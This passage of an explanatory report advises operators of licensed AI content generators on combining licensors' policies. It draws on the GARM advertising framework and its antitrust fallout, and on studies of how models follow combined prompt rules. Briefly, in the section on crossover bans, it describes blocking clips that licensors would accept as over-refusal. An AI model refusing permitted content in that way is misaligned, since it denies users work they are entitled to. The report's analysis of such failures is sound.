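| Permission conflict (high severity) | One policy allows what another forbids | The studio allows friendly ghosts, and the publisher forbids them in its house |
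| Response-type conflict | The policies call for different responses on the same topic | For a deathbed scene, the studio wants a refusal and the estate wants a person to decide |
| Unique risk | Only one policy covers the topic | Only the estate restricts changes to lyrics |

Baracaldo and colleagues built the program after watching people do this work by hand. Five specialists, including lawyers and AI scientists, discussed 102 imperfect draft policies. A sixth person, who had authority in the organisation, decided which to approve. The group removed duplicates, regrouped related risks and rejected some policies as unnecessary, which left 80. This worked because a single organisation owned all the policies, whereas an operator can't discard a licensor's condition just because it seems unnecessary.

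The reports need some adjustment for licences. Many permission conflicts between licensors need no new decision, because under deny-overrides the publisher's ban applies even if the studio allows the same content. Unique risks are normal when each licensor owns something different. The operator also needs a separate check for conflicts between obligations, because the format has no list of required content.

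Topic similarity can also miss conflicts between rules that share little wording, as happened with the police rules on uniforms. The system in *Policy Central* has another method. A cheap model compares every section of one document with every requirement in another, and a stronger model checks the pairs it flags. This method found 16 of 26 known conflicts. It found 23 when the researchers narrowed the search to the right section and 16 possible requirements, so finding the right pair was harder than judging it. Baracaldo and colleagues advise having experts verify their program's output, and an operator should also have people look for conflicts that no program has flagged.

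In *GVD*, Sediqin and Thoppanahalli (2026) compare rules across successive versions of company documents without using a large language model. Their software suppresses duplicates, sends only consequential changes to a reviewer and keeps the version history. It classified how rules relate with an F1 score of 0.94 on 120 documents. An operator could use a similar check when a licensor sends revised terms. But the test covered ordinary company documents, and rules about the mood of a scene may be harder to compare.

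### Keeping a policy for each licensor

With separate policies, the software loads only the clauses for the property in the scene, so an operator with three hundred licensors may give the model only two policies. Each clause keeps its number and approved wording, so when a check blocks a scene, the operator can log which clause caused the block and ask its licensor about it.

Removing a licensor is also simple. The operator withdraws that licensor's policy, marks the licensor's property as unlicensed in the register, and leaves the other policies unchanged. The operator should archive the old policy in case it later has to explain an output made while the licence was in force.

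Separate storage helps with confidentiality too. The operator can show the studio its own clauses and test results without revealing what the publisher negotiated. It would have to redact a merged document first, and explanatory notes like those in UniAPO would add to the redaction because they would record whose rule was overridden. Fortnite provides no evidence on this point, because its partners' terms are public. Epic Games' *IP Partner Licensing Program* lists each partner's share of creators' earnings, such as 15% for LEGO and 12% for The Walking Dead Universe.

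Some information can still leak. If the model tells a user that the studio forbids frightening scenes, the publisher can read that message too. The operator could tell users only that the fox and the house can't appear together in that way, and keep the clause number in its own records.

Instructions kept in separate files can still affect one another once the software puts them into the same prompt. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) tested an AI agent that scores job advertisements against a candidate's CV on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding one irrelevant category to a rules file shared by several parts of the agent raised the average score from 2.72 to 2.89, although no recommendation changed. Adding a separate 200-line set of instructions for judging recipes had no detectable effect.

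The result is mildly reassuring for an operator, because adding another licensor's policy is more like adding the recipe instructions. However, the experiment used only one agent, one model and 12 job advertisements. The operator should be especially careful when editing instructions that apply to all licensors. It can also run the policy classifier separately for each licensor's policy, so that one licensor's wording can't affect how the classifier applies another's.

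When two policies apply to the same scene, the operator still needs a combining rule such as deny-overrides. Mason found that prompts assembled from separate parts tend to fail where the parts meet. In Google's Gemini CLI, another programming agent, each part worked on its own, but the part that summarised long conversations could lose data that the agent had saved. If the studio and the publisher agree on an exception for the fox in the haunted house, the operator should store it as a joint clause that names both companies. The clause lapses if either licence ends, and neither company's policy has to change.

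### Forbidding the model to mix licensors' property

Fortnite avoids most of these problems by keeping partner brands apart, even when the other owner agrees to combine them. Epic Games' Star Wars rules let creators use other assets that Epic supplies, but not those of its other licensing partners, such as LEGO, TMNT (*Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*) and The Walking Dead Universe. Disney also bars creators from adding anything derived from film or television, or characters from major video-game franchises, to a Star Wars island, even if the creators own the property. Epic's *Squid Game* rules also exclude other partners' assets, such as LEGO's.

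The LEGO rules are less clear. Epic Games forbids creators to mix LEGO assets with other third-party property, but then allows "IP Program Assets or assets provided to you directly by Epic Games". The page doesn't define "IP Program Assets", which could mean every partner's assets or only the LEGO assets that creators receive through the programme. Under the first reading, the LEGO Group might accept a TMNT character on a LEGO island. The second reading fits better with the ban just before it. The ambiguity doesn't matter for combining LEGO with Star Wars or *Squid Game*, because those brands' rules forbid the combination anyway. To combine LEGO with another partner's assets, a creator would have to read that partner's rules and probably ask Epic.

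A ban saves the operator from having to review each combination of licensors. The number of possible pairs among n licensors is

n(n − 1)/2,

which is 45 for ten licensors and 4,950 for a hundred. A ban also prevents any suggestion that one brand endorses another, and avoids disputes about money. If creators could mix Star Wars and LEGO, Epic would have to decide whether to deduct both companies' shares of the earnings in full or divide a smaller share between them.

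A ban on crossovers blocks even the harmless ones. The estate accepts cartoon characters that sing in the singer's voice, and the studio may be happy for its fox to sing, but the ban would still block a clip of the fox singing in that voice. Blocking it is compliance if a licensor demanded the ban, but if the operator introduced the ban for convenience, blocking any clip the licensors would have accepted is an over-refusal. Some owners do agree to crossovers when Epic arranges them. The LEGO rules bar third-party property from an island's thumbnail even if Fortnite already has a LEGO version of it, so such versions evidently exist.

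The operator also has to define what counts as mixing. Fortnite's Darth Vader combined Disney's character with James Earl Jones's voice, so a ban on combining any two owners' rights would have ruled out this one character. A workable ban prohibits mixing separate brands but allows a single character to involve several owners' rights. Enforcing it still depends on detecting every brand in the output.

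### Which arrangement suits which operator

None of these studies compares the three arrangements on licensed material, so the table is based only on the reasoning above.

| | Number of licensors | How often their property meets | How often terms change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged policy | A few | In most outputs | Rarely |
| Separate policies | From a few to hundreds | Sometimes, in varying combinations | Often |
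| Ban on mixing | Many | Rarely, or users have little interest in mixtures | Often |

A merged policy makes sense when, for example, an app tells one story with three licensors' characters in nearly every scene. The same clauses always apply, and all three licensors can read and approve one document if they don't mind seeing each other's terms. The operator should still keep the original clauses, because it will need them if one licensor leaves.

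Most operators with more than a few licensors should keep separate policies. They can ban unreviewed pairings of brands by default and lift the ban for a pair once both licensors agree. The blocked requests show which pairs are worth negotiating first. If users often ask for the fox in the haunted house but never for the fox in a racing game, the operator can leave the racing game for later.

The case against merging is stronger when terms change often. If an operator has 50 licences that each last two years, one comes up for renewal about every two weeks on average. Each time, the operator could have to rewrite a merged policy and retest all of it. With separate policies, the operator replaces one file and retests the outputs that use that licensor's property, along with any joint clauses that name the licensor.

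## A shared standard, and what advertising learned from one

If three hundred licensors each write their own policy and define "frightening" differently, the operator has to clarify and test three hundred clauses on that subject alone. The licensors could instead share a set of categories, with a floor of minimum restrictions that binds everyone and graded levels above it. The floor might rule out graphic torture, whoever owns the characters. Within that limit, the studio could accept only mild fright and the estate could accept any amount.

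Age ratings in Fortnite already work much like this. Epic sets a maximum rating that applies to every island, the LEGO Group chooses a lower maximum, and neither company has to define "suitable for teenagers".

### How levels combine

Suppose a standard grades fright as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (strong), and licensor i accepts scenes up to level mᵢ. A scene that uses the property of n licensors may then go no higher than

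min(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ).

This gives "most restrictive wins" a clear meaning within each category, much as YouTube's ranking does for Content ID. An obligation sets a minimum level instead of a maximum. If the studio accepts at most level 1 and the publisher demands at least level 2, the operator can see the conflict by comparing the two levels before it signs the second licence.

A shared standard loses some of the detail in licensors' own clauses. The studio's finished clause allows a scare that ends in laughter, which gave the operator a possible compromise for the haunted house. If the standard put every slammed door at level 2, the studio's setting would block a clip that the studio would have approved. Licensors could add exceptions to their levels, but each exception brings back some of the private wording that the standard was meant to replace.

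### The advertising framework

Advertisers have tried this kind of standard on a large scale. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content. The industry distinguishes brand safety, which concerns content that no advertiser should pay for, from brand suitability, which depends on the brand. An airline might not want its advertisements beside an article about a plane crash, but a clothing company might not mind.

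GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* covers both. It has 12 categories:

- adult and explicit sexual content
- arms and ammunition
- crime and human rights violations
- death, injury or military conflict
- online piracy
- hate speech
- obscenity and profanity
- drugs, tobacco and alcohol
- spam or harmful content
- terrorism
- debated sensitive social issues
- misinformation

Each category has a floor, which describes content "not appropriate for any advertising support". Above the floor, the framework sorts sensitive content into high, medium and low risk. Advertisers can choose different levels for the whole company, a brand or a single campaign. The floors and risk levels together need 48 short definitions, however many advertisers use them.

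The row on arms and ammunition shows how the grading works.

| Level | Content, abridged |
|---|---|
| Floor | Promoting illegal arms sales; explaining how to get or make illegal arms; "Glamorization of illegal arms for the purpose of harm to others" |
| High risk | "Gratuitous depiction" of illegal sale or possession; illegal arms put to "inappropriate uses" |
| Medium risk | "Dramatic depiction of weapons use presented in the context of entertainment"; breaking news and opinion pieces |
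| Low risk | Educational or scientific treatment; news features |

Several of these words need defining, as "respectful" does. Readers can disagree about when a depiction becomes "gratuitous", and whether a film glamorises a gun or just shows one. What counts as "illegal" depends on the country. A newspaper report on a shooting moves from medium to low risk when it counts as a feature instead of breaking news, even if the facts and photographs are the same. The floor, which no advertiser can opt out of, also uses vague words. For social issues, it rules out "insensitive, irresponsible and harmful treatment".

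GARM's framework would be too coarse for most licensors. It rates dramatic depictions in entertainment as medium risk in nearly every category, so a lightsaber duel and a realistic gunfight would usually get the same grade. Advertisers mainly needed to tell a documentary from a thriller, but a cartoon studio would want several levels within medium risk to tell one cartoon fight from another.

Mistakes in a shared text also reach everyone who uses it. The high-risk entry for spam repeats the entry for online piracy, apparently through a copying error, so it doesn't describe high-risk spam.

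Platforms had to connect these definitions to their own controls. Several introduced settings that approximated GARM's levels across all the categories at once. A single setting is simple to choose, but it can't serve an advertiser that accepts swearing but objects to weapons. WFA's *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents* gave platforms a voluntary template for disclosing what content each setting included. The template relied on self-reporting and left out settings customised for particular advertisers or agencies. An AI operator that adopts common categories would need a similar table showing which of its classifier's labels and thresholds correspond to each level. It should also let licensors choose a level for each category separately.

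### How consistently companies applied the categories

Advertisers hire verification companies, whose software labels web pages and can keep advertisements off them. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compared the labels that three of these companies, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Oracle, gave to 4,352 news articles on 51 websites. The labels often conflicted. For example, Oracle labeled one Forbes article about crime as unsafe because of crime, IAS labeled it as unsafe with a low risk of violence, and DoubleVerify labeled it as safe.

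The conflicts don't show which company was right, and some may come from different cut-offs rather than mistakes. But according to PPC Land, IAS and DoubleVerify had built much of their business around measurement aligned with GARM's framework. Sharing definitions evidently did not guarantee that they would reach the same verdicts. Licensors could have the same problem if two operators used the same standard with different classifiers. The studio would choose "mild fright" for both and get noticeably different scenes.

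Cautious labelling can be expensive for publishers. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* examined code and network traffic from news websites, along with public archives. Adalytics, which investigates online advertising, estimated these shares of articles labelled "brand unsafe":

| Website | Share labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| The Economist | 21% |
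| The New York Times | 30.3% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 43% |
| Vice | 52.8% |

Adalytics attributes such labels partly to keyword rules, which can't distinguish a report about a murder from an incitement to commit one. A label removes an advertisement only if the advertiser's settings act on it, so the figures don't measure lost sales. Cautious advertisers may also have wanted some of the labels, since GARM rated breaking news about violence as medium risk. But if a licensor's "no weapons" became a keyword filter, it could block the fox at a photo shoot because of the word "shoot".

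Advertisements also appeared beside content that the floor should have excluded. In August 2024 Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* reported that major brands' advertisements had run on user-written pages whose titles included a racial slur and "Decapitation". Many of the pages carried code from DoubleVerify and IAS. AdExchanger's *Adalytics report challenges verifiers and pubs that claim 100% brand safe media* reported that the investigation began after a large brand asked for a review of its safety standards, although its suppliers had assured it that its placements were 100% suitable.

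Both companies rejected the findings. DoubleVerify said the outcomes were "manipulated" and accused Adalytics of picking out offensive pages and engineering situations in which advertisements would load. Integral Ad Science (IAS) objected in *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report* that the presence of its code doesn't mean blocking was switched on. An advertiser may pay IAS only to monitor where its advertisements appear, or may have chosen its own list of permitted sites.

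These replies weaken any estimate of how often the tools failed, because Adalytics had searched for bad pages instead of sampling at random and couldn't see the advertisers' settings. The replies do less to explain the assurance of 100%. In a later Adalytics report, *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website*, several major advertisers said their verification companies had marked every measured ad on an image-hosting site as safe or suitable. Archived pages showed ads from some of the same advertisers beside explicit sexual images. Either the perfect scores were wrong, or the companies hadn't measured those ads, which would also make the scores misleading.

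DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had again misrepresented how its code works, but it expanded its content monitoring after the report, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring After Report*. If an operator gives a licensor a score of 100%, the licensor should ask which outputs the operator measured and have someone other than the classifier's supplier inspect a sample of them.

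### How the framework ended

GARM's framework collapsed for legal and political reasons. X, formerly Twitter, lost many advertisers after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. X later alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising there that November and December, and that dozens more cut their spending substantially. In July 2024 the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organising members to deprive disfavoured outlets of income. X sued the WFA and a group of advertisers on 6 August, and the WFA discontinued GARM two days later. The defendants eventually included the LEGO Group.

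On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case, ruling that even if the advertisers had organised a boycott, X had not described the kind of harm that American antitrust law exists to prevent. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* gives the two main reasons. X had not alleged that the boycott was meant to help a rival network corner the market, and the advertisers had not tried to stop anyone else from buying space on X. Boyle dismissed the claims against some foreign defendants solely for lack of jurisdiction.

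X and the WFA settled on 29 July. The WFA said it would neither revive GARM nor create a similar programme, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X continued its appeal against ten advertisers, and the US Justice Department sided with X, as MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reported in August. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

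On 15 April 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, three of the agencies that buy advertising space for other companies. X had complained that buyers combined against a seller, whereas the FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026) alleged that the agencies, which still competed for clients, had stopped competing on brand safety by agreeing on a common minimum standard. The six largest agencies handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in American media buying in 2023, or 52%.

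According to the complaint, the agencies agreed on the first version of the floor in 2018, before GARM existed, and GARM later spread it through the industry. The FTC accepts that advertisers need brand safety and don't want to appear beside pornography or terrorism. Its objections mainly concern "debated sensitive social issues" and "misinformation", a category that GARM added in 2022. The FTC also notes that the graded levels let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept, whereas the floor did not.

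All three agencies settled on the day the FTC sued, without admitting wrongdoing, and the court has since approved the orders. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP's American media-buying business for ten years, has three main parts:

- The agency may not agree with competing agencies to restrict business with publishers over their news or their political and social commentary.
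- It may not use lists that sort publishers by political viewpoint, by compliance with an outside body's journalistic standards, or by commitment to diversity.
- It may use such a list if a client expressly asks for it, but it may not offer that client's list to anyone else.

A monitor checks compliance for the first five years. Omnicom and IPG, which have since merged, had accepted a similar order in 2025. Havas, the last of the six, settled after the FTC sued it on 30 June 2026, and the court approved that order too.

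### Whether common standards are collusion

Before 2018, according to the FTC, the agencies had "separate views and vocabulary on harmful content". Omnicom, for example, had a scorecard that weighed risk against cost for each client. The FTC argues that a common minimum standard removed the risk of losing business to a rival with a more precise filter, which could have let clients advertise on more sites at a lower price. Its complaint quotes a vice president of the agencies' trade association as saying that on safety they "have to put competition aside".

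The complaint also alleges that GARM's leader tried to turn a shared definition against one company by proposing that misinformation include "willfully misleading" content. The aim was allegedly to catch the conservative website Breitbart, which was said to mislead by selecting facts. The final framework includes the phrase "willfully misleading."

The advertisers' defence was that they shared a vocabulary but made their own decisions. The WFA has repeatedly said that its standards were voluntary and that members could reject them. *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that the companies X sued said they had each decided where to spend their money, and had worried about X's commitment to brand safety after Musk dismissed staff who worked on it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the dismissal in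 *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* because X had shown almost no sign that anyone benefited improperly or that consumers suffered. It also sees a threat to free speech when government agencies help suppress boycotts with a political element.

A common vocabulary can help competition too. A small agency can't easily write and test its own definitions of 12 kinds of content, and a publisher can't adapt to a different set from every buyer. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* calls for common standards because publishers who get conflicting labels can't tell how to keep their advertising income.

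Neither case has settled the question. The FTC's orders are agreements, so no court has ruled that the floor was illegal. Boyle's ruling concerned what X had alleged and may be reversed on appeal. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, argues in *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* that Boyle confused two questions: whether X suffered the right kind of harm, and whether the boycott reduced competition at all. The Institute thinks X adequately alleged the first and takes no position on the second.

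The FTC's case is most convincing on the agencies' agreement about what to exclude, and weakest where they agreed only on a name for the excluded material. Much of its evidence is the agencies' own remarks about speaking with one voice. It has less evidence that clients lost money or received worse tools, which it mostly infers from how competing agencies would normally behave.

### What licensors could agree on together

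Licensors compete to license characters, voices and songs. If the largest studios jointly told every operator to accept their floor or get no licences, an operator could argue that it had lost the chance to bargain with each studio. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, makes a closely related argument for X. Yun argues that when members of a trade association negotiate together for better terms, they directly harm the company they deal with. This argument fits licensors rather well, although the appeals court has not yet decided whether to accept it.

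The comparison has limits. The FTC's orders bind advertising agencies in the United States and concern news and viewpoints, not the use of fictional characters. A copyright owner acting alone has wide freedom to refuse a licence. A joint ban on sexual pictures of children's characters would probably worry a competition authority much less than a joint ban on "misinformation". "Nothing political" is closer to what the FTC objected to, so licensors should be particularly careful about agreeing on it together.

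Commenting on the orders, Proskauer advises companies in joint initiatives to make competitively sensitive choices independently, and warns that coordination on quality can break the law even if nobody discusses prices. This suggests that licensors should share the definitions but each choose their own levels. The operator can make this easier by writing the categories itself and offering every licensor the same form, much as Epic's brand rules seem to follow one template. It should not tell one licensor which levels another has chosen, or recommend a "usual" setting based on competitors' answers. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a lawyer would still have to check the arrangement in each country.

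A trade body can take a larger role in some negotiations, as the Motion Picture Association did with ByteDance. But their agreement is meant to prevent unlicensed copying, and doesn't set common conditions for licences the studios would otherwise compete to sell.

Four days after GARM's sudden closure, WPP's media business told its partners that it would keep following GARM's standards, and the FTC later cited this as a sign that the coordination could resume. The closure also means a licence that says only "GARM medium risk or lower" would now depend on a text that nobody maintains. A licensor and an operator who rely on an outside standard should attach a dated copy to the licence and agree what happens if the publisher changes or withdraws the standard.

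### Why licensors should not vote on each scene

Even under a lawful standard, someone has to decide which category a scene belongs to. A vote among the licensors can produce contradictory answers, even though it seems fair.

Suppose the fox waves a wooden sword while it sings in the singer's voice inside the haunted house. Nothing else is objectionable, so the licensors agree that the scene is unsuitable only if it shows a weapon and scenes with weapons are unsuitable. They vote on each statement.

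| | "This shows a weapon" | "Weapon scenes are unsuitable" | "This scene is unsuitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publisher | Yes | No | No |
| Estate | No, it's a toy | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each licensor is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by holding that the scene shows a weapon, that weapon scenes are unsuitable, and that the scene is suitable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It isn't rare. If three voters each answer the first two questions by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%, produce the contradiction.

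The licensors could vote only on the first two statements and derive the third from them. The scene would then count as unsuitable, although two of the three licensors would have accepted it. This method also rewards dishonesty. The publisher wants the scene allowed, so it could claim that the sword is a toy. A majority would then deny that the scene shows a weapon, and the scene would pass.

Voting only on the final question gives the opposite result and leaves the operator without a reason it can reuse. The publisher accepts the scene because it doesn't mind weapons, and the estate accepts it because it considers the sword a toy. If the next user asks for a steel sword, the estate votes no and the scene loses two to one. An operator that had stored the first ruling as "swords are fine" would wrongly allow the second scene.

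Deny-overrides avoids the contradiction for a single clip because it doesn't count votes. The studio thinks the scene is unsuitable, so the operator can't release it with the studio's fox. But licensors who maintain a standard together also have to decide what counts as a weapon and which scenes fall below the floor. If their committee votes on definitions and disputed scenes at separate meetings, its rulings on the scenes can contradict its definitions.

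The operator can prevent this by using the standard to settle the first question and letting each licensor decide the second. If a wooden sword counts as a weapon under the standard, "this scene is unsuitable" means the same as "weapon scenes are unsuitable", so votes on the two statements can't conflict. If it doesn't, the scene is suitable for everyone. This division also matches the legal advice, since the licensors share only a definition.

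Whoever writes the definition still has considerable power, because the estate loses its argument about toys if the standard treats all swords alike. The remedy is for drafters to collect such disagreements and split the category where they recur. With separate entries for toy and real weapons, the estate can accept toys and reject real weapons, the studio can reject both, and the publisher can accept both.

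## Making the model follow the combined policy

Once the operator has settled the policy's clauses, it can write them into the generating model's prompt, have a policy classifier check the outputs, or train a model on the policy. Adding a new or changed licence to a prompt takes minutes, while training it into a model can take months, but models often misapply rules given only in a prompt.

### The policy in the prompt

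With policy-as-prompt, the operator inserts the approved clauses into the system prompt and the model applies them to each request. If the estate's licence ends, the operator deletes the estate's clauses, and the change takes effect from the next request. The model processes the clauses again for every request, which adds to the running cost.

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, set out five challenges for platforms that moderate users' content this way. All five also matter for licences:

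- It is hard to verify that a prompt conveys what the policy means. A human reviewer can ask the estate about "respectful", but with a model the operator can only compare its decisions with people's.
- Changes in structure and formatting can change the decisions, even if the meaning stays the same.
- Policy writers may drift towards rules that models handle well. A studio that objects to cruelty might end up with a ban on blood because blood is easier to check.
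- The jobs of policy staff and engineers start to merge. An engineer who shortens a clause to save space may change how the model applies a licence that the engineer has never read.
- Responsibility is hard to trace. After a bad output, the fault may lie in the clause, in the model's reading of it, or in both.

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how the formatting of a policy affects GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in sorting playlist requests into categories such as hate and self-harm. They used 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed and that the platform's moderators had helped label. They rewrote the policy in several styles with nearly the same meaning. Accuracy was highest for prompts organised into sections and bullet points and lowest for wordy ones. Switching from plain text to a data format such as XML or JSON also changed the accuracy.

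Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but they answered some requests differently and their accuracy differed by category. An operator that tidies its prompt could therefore see no change in the overall score while the model gets better at following the studio's clauses and worse at following the estate's. After any edit, the operator should check the results for each licensor separately.

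Adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, though more in some categories than in others. This supports including licensors' rulings on borderline cases in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may be less sensitive to formatting. Palla and colleagues recommend testing a policy in several formats and recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

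### When several rules apply to one request

COPAL, the test system that supplied the trigger, scope and effect form for clauses, provides the most direct evidence on combined rules. Liu and colleagues generated 30 fictional companies with 882 policy rules in total. Each company's chatbot had all the company's rules in its system prompt, about 29 on average. The researchers then produced 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For each request, they fixed in advance a "handling contract" that listed what a correct reply had to include and avoid. A reply counted as an error if it left out anything required or included anything forbidden.

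The nine models they tested made errors in 33.1% of their replies. GPT-5.5 did best, with 15.89%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst, with 49.33%.

For five of the models, the researchers also split each combined request into separate requests that involved one rule each. The models failed on 2.42–4.15% of these, compared with 15.89–49.33% of the combined requests. Depending on the model, 13.56–43.33% of the combined requests failed even though the model had handled each of their rules correctly in isolation.

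Some increase is unavoidable, because a reply that has to satisfy more rules has more chances to break one. The combined requests involved 2.57 rules on average, and the average error on a single rule was 2.98%. If the errors were independent, the error rate on combined requests would be

1 − 0.9702²·⁵⁷ ≈ 7.5%.

The five models' actual error rate was 31.11%. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the error rate was 29.25% for the shortest quarter of the combined requests and 30.65% for the longest. The rate was also about the same for requests with two rules (31.36%) and with three (31.09%). When a request involved several rules that did not affect one another, the models failed only 1.33% of the time.

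Liu and colleagues based the requests on four ways rules interact. The examples below are invented, and the error rates are averages over the nine models.

| Pattern | What the reply has to do | Example from a licence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope restriction | Provide the allowed part and leave out the rest | Draw the fox's picnic without the branded drink the user asked for | 28% |
| Prerequisite gating | Meet a condition before providing the content | Get the estate's approval before singing new lyrics | 41% |
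| Selective disclosure | Give some information and keep other information back | Say who owns the fox but not how its next film ends | 34% |
| Workflow transfer | Stop and hand the request over | Send a deathbed scene to the estate instead of writing it | 34% |

Prerequisite gating was the hardest pattern for seven of the nine models. Requests designed to elicit the content before the condition was met produced errors 55.2% of the time. An operator can avoid this failure by enforcing the condition in ordinary software instead of relying on the model. For example, the software can be set not to voice new lyrics until someone has recorded the estate's approval. It can also hand over the deathbed scenes once a classifier has identified them.

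Liu and colleagues aimed each request at a particular weakness, so the 33.1% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. When they chose rule combinations the same way but without this targeting, two test models failed on 10.69% of the requests, compared with 31.94% for the full method. The lower rate is not far above what independent errors would produce.

An audit of real traffic suggests that the test design is not the only cause of the problem. People labelled 1,000 exchanges from an unnamed company's deployed chatbots.

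| Policies involved | Exchanges | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None that clearly applied | 183 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 29.0% |

Exchanges that involved more than one policy made up nearly half of the sample and 79.3% of the errors. If each policy had an independent 9.4% chance of error, the error rate would be about 18% for two policies and 26% for three. The observed rate for these exchanges was somewhat higher, at 29.0%. Requests that involve several policies may also be harder for other reasons, and this kind of audit can't separate those effects.

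Liu and colleagues also tested the public chatbots of three American cities with 30 targeted requests each. Tampa's chatbot failed on 43.3% of the requests, Denver's on 50.0% and Seabrook's on 53.3%. The researchers had designed these requests to find failures too, so the result shows that deployed systems have this weakness but not how often residents encounter it.

COPAL has other limits for an operator with many licensors. Its main test used generated companies and text replies. An automatic judge scored the replies. In a check against 200 human verdicts, it missed 30.4% of the errors that people found, so the true error rates may be higher. Each company had a single set of rules, and the researchers kept only requests with a clear correct response. Licensors write separately, use the same words differently, and sometimes set restrictions that no single output can satisfy, which probably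 makes their clauses harder to follow. However, AI companies have released stronger models since the test.

### Contradictory instructions

An operator can't count on the model to point out conflicts left in the prompt. *ConInstruct* added contradictory requirements to 100 writing and planning tasks. When asked to look for conflicts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected them with an F1 score of 87.3%. Without that request, it mentioned them in 45% of tasks with one or two conflicts, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-4o answered without mentioning a conflict in 97.5% of cases.

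Instructing GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask about them helped. It then raised the conflict in 96% of the tasks that had one, but it also asked for clarification in 40% of the tasks that had none. A video service that did this would pester users about conflicts that don't exist. This is another reason to check for conflicts when adding a clause to the policy, where a false alarm takes a member of staff only a few minutes to deal with.

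In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. They gave 14 open-weight models 1,080 software tasks with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different naming styles for the same data field. They kept each instruction's text fixed and changed only its position, its label and the type of message that carried it. Across nearly 1.9 million replies, models again rarely mentioned a conflict. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, no model mentioned the conflict or hedged more than 2.92% of the time.

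When both instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share fell to 23–63%. *ConInstruct* found the opposite within a single message, with models more likely to satisfy the later requirement. The two studies used different models and tasks, and it isn't clear which difference matters. An operator therefore can't enforce a ranking of licensors by putting the most important licensor's restrictions at the top or bottom of the prompt.

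Putting the policy in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, even though developers often train models to give the system prompt priority over what users write. When Laddha and colleagues put an instruction first in the system message, all of Alibaba's Qwen models they tested usually followed a conflicting instruction that came later. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed the system-level instruction in 63% and 76% of such conflicts. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an instruction more often when the same words appeared in a labelled user message instead of the system message.

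These conflicts were mostly about harmless formatting, and a model may follow rules more reliably when they resemble its safety training. However, many licence clauses look more like format rules. Nothing in a model's general training would make it keep the fox's hat on when a user asks for it to come off.

Laddha and colleagues also stated the ranking explicitly by tagging each instruction with a priority from 1 to 6. One Qwen model obeyed the ranking in 98.51% of the replies that followed one of the instructions, but in 87.08% when the count included replies that followed neither. By this broader count, no model reached 95%, even with only two levels of priority. If licensors have agreed on a ranking, the operator's software should apply it and give the model only the clause that prevails.

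### Longer lists of rules

As the list of rules grows, a model becomes more likely to break at least one, even if it follows each rule as well as before. A model that obeys each rule 97% of the time would obey all ten rules in a list only 74% of the time, if its errors were independent.

A long list could also make each rule harder to follow, but the evidence is mixed. Laddha and colleagues varied the number of instructions in a prompt from 2 to 12 and found no consistent effect, though they used only ten sets of instructions. In COPAL, the models made few errors on single rules even with about 29 rules in the prompt. Palla and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' performance dropped well before the input reached its maximum length.

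An operator with three hundred licensors would have hundreds or thousands of clauses, and none of these experiments used that many. The operator can avoid prompts of that size by loading only the clauses for the property in the scene. COPAL's failures came mainly from rules that affect one another, so the operator should then focus its testing on licensors whose property often appears together.

### Classifiers that read the policy

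An operator can use a policy classifier to catch the generating model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models built for this purpose. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. The operator can change the policy by editing the text, whereas a traditional classifier has to be retrained on new examples.

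OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which checked images and Sora videos in steps and blocked unsafe ones. In some recent launches, this kind of checking took up to 16% of the total computing power. To reduce that share, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content in a risky area, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. The gpt-oss-safeguard models handle only text, so an operator could use them on requests, scripts and transcripts but would need another tool to check pictures.

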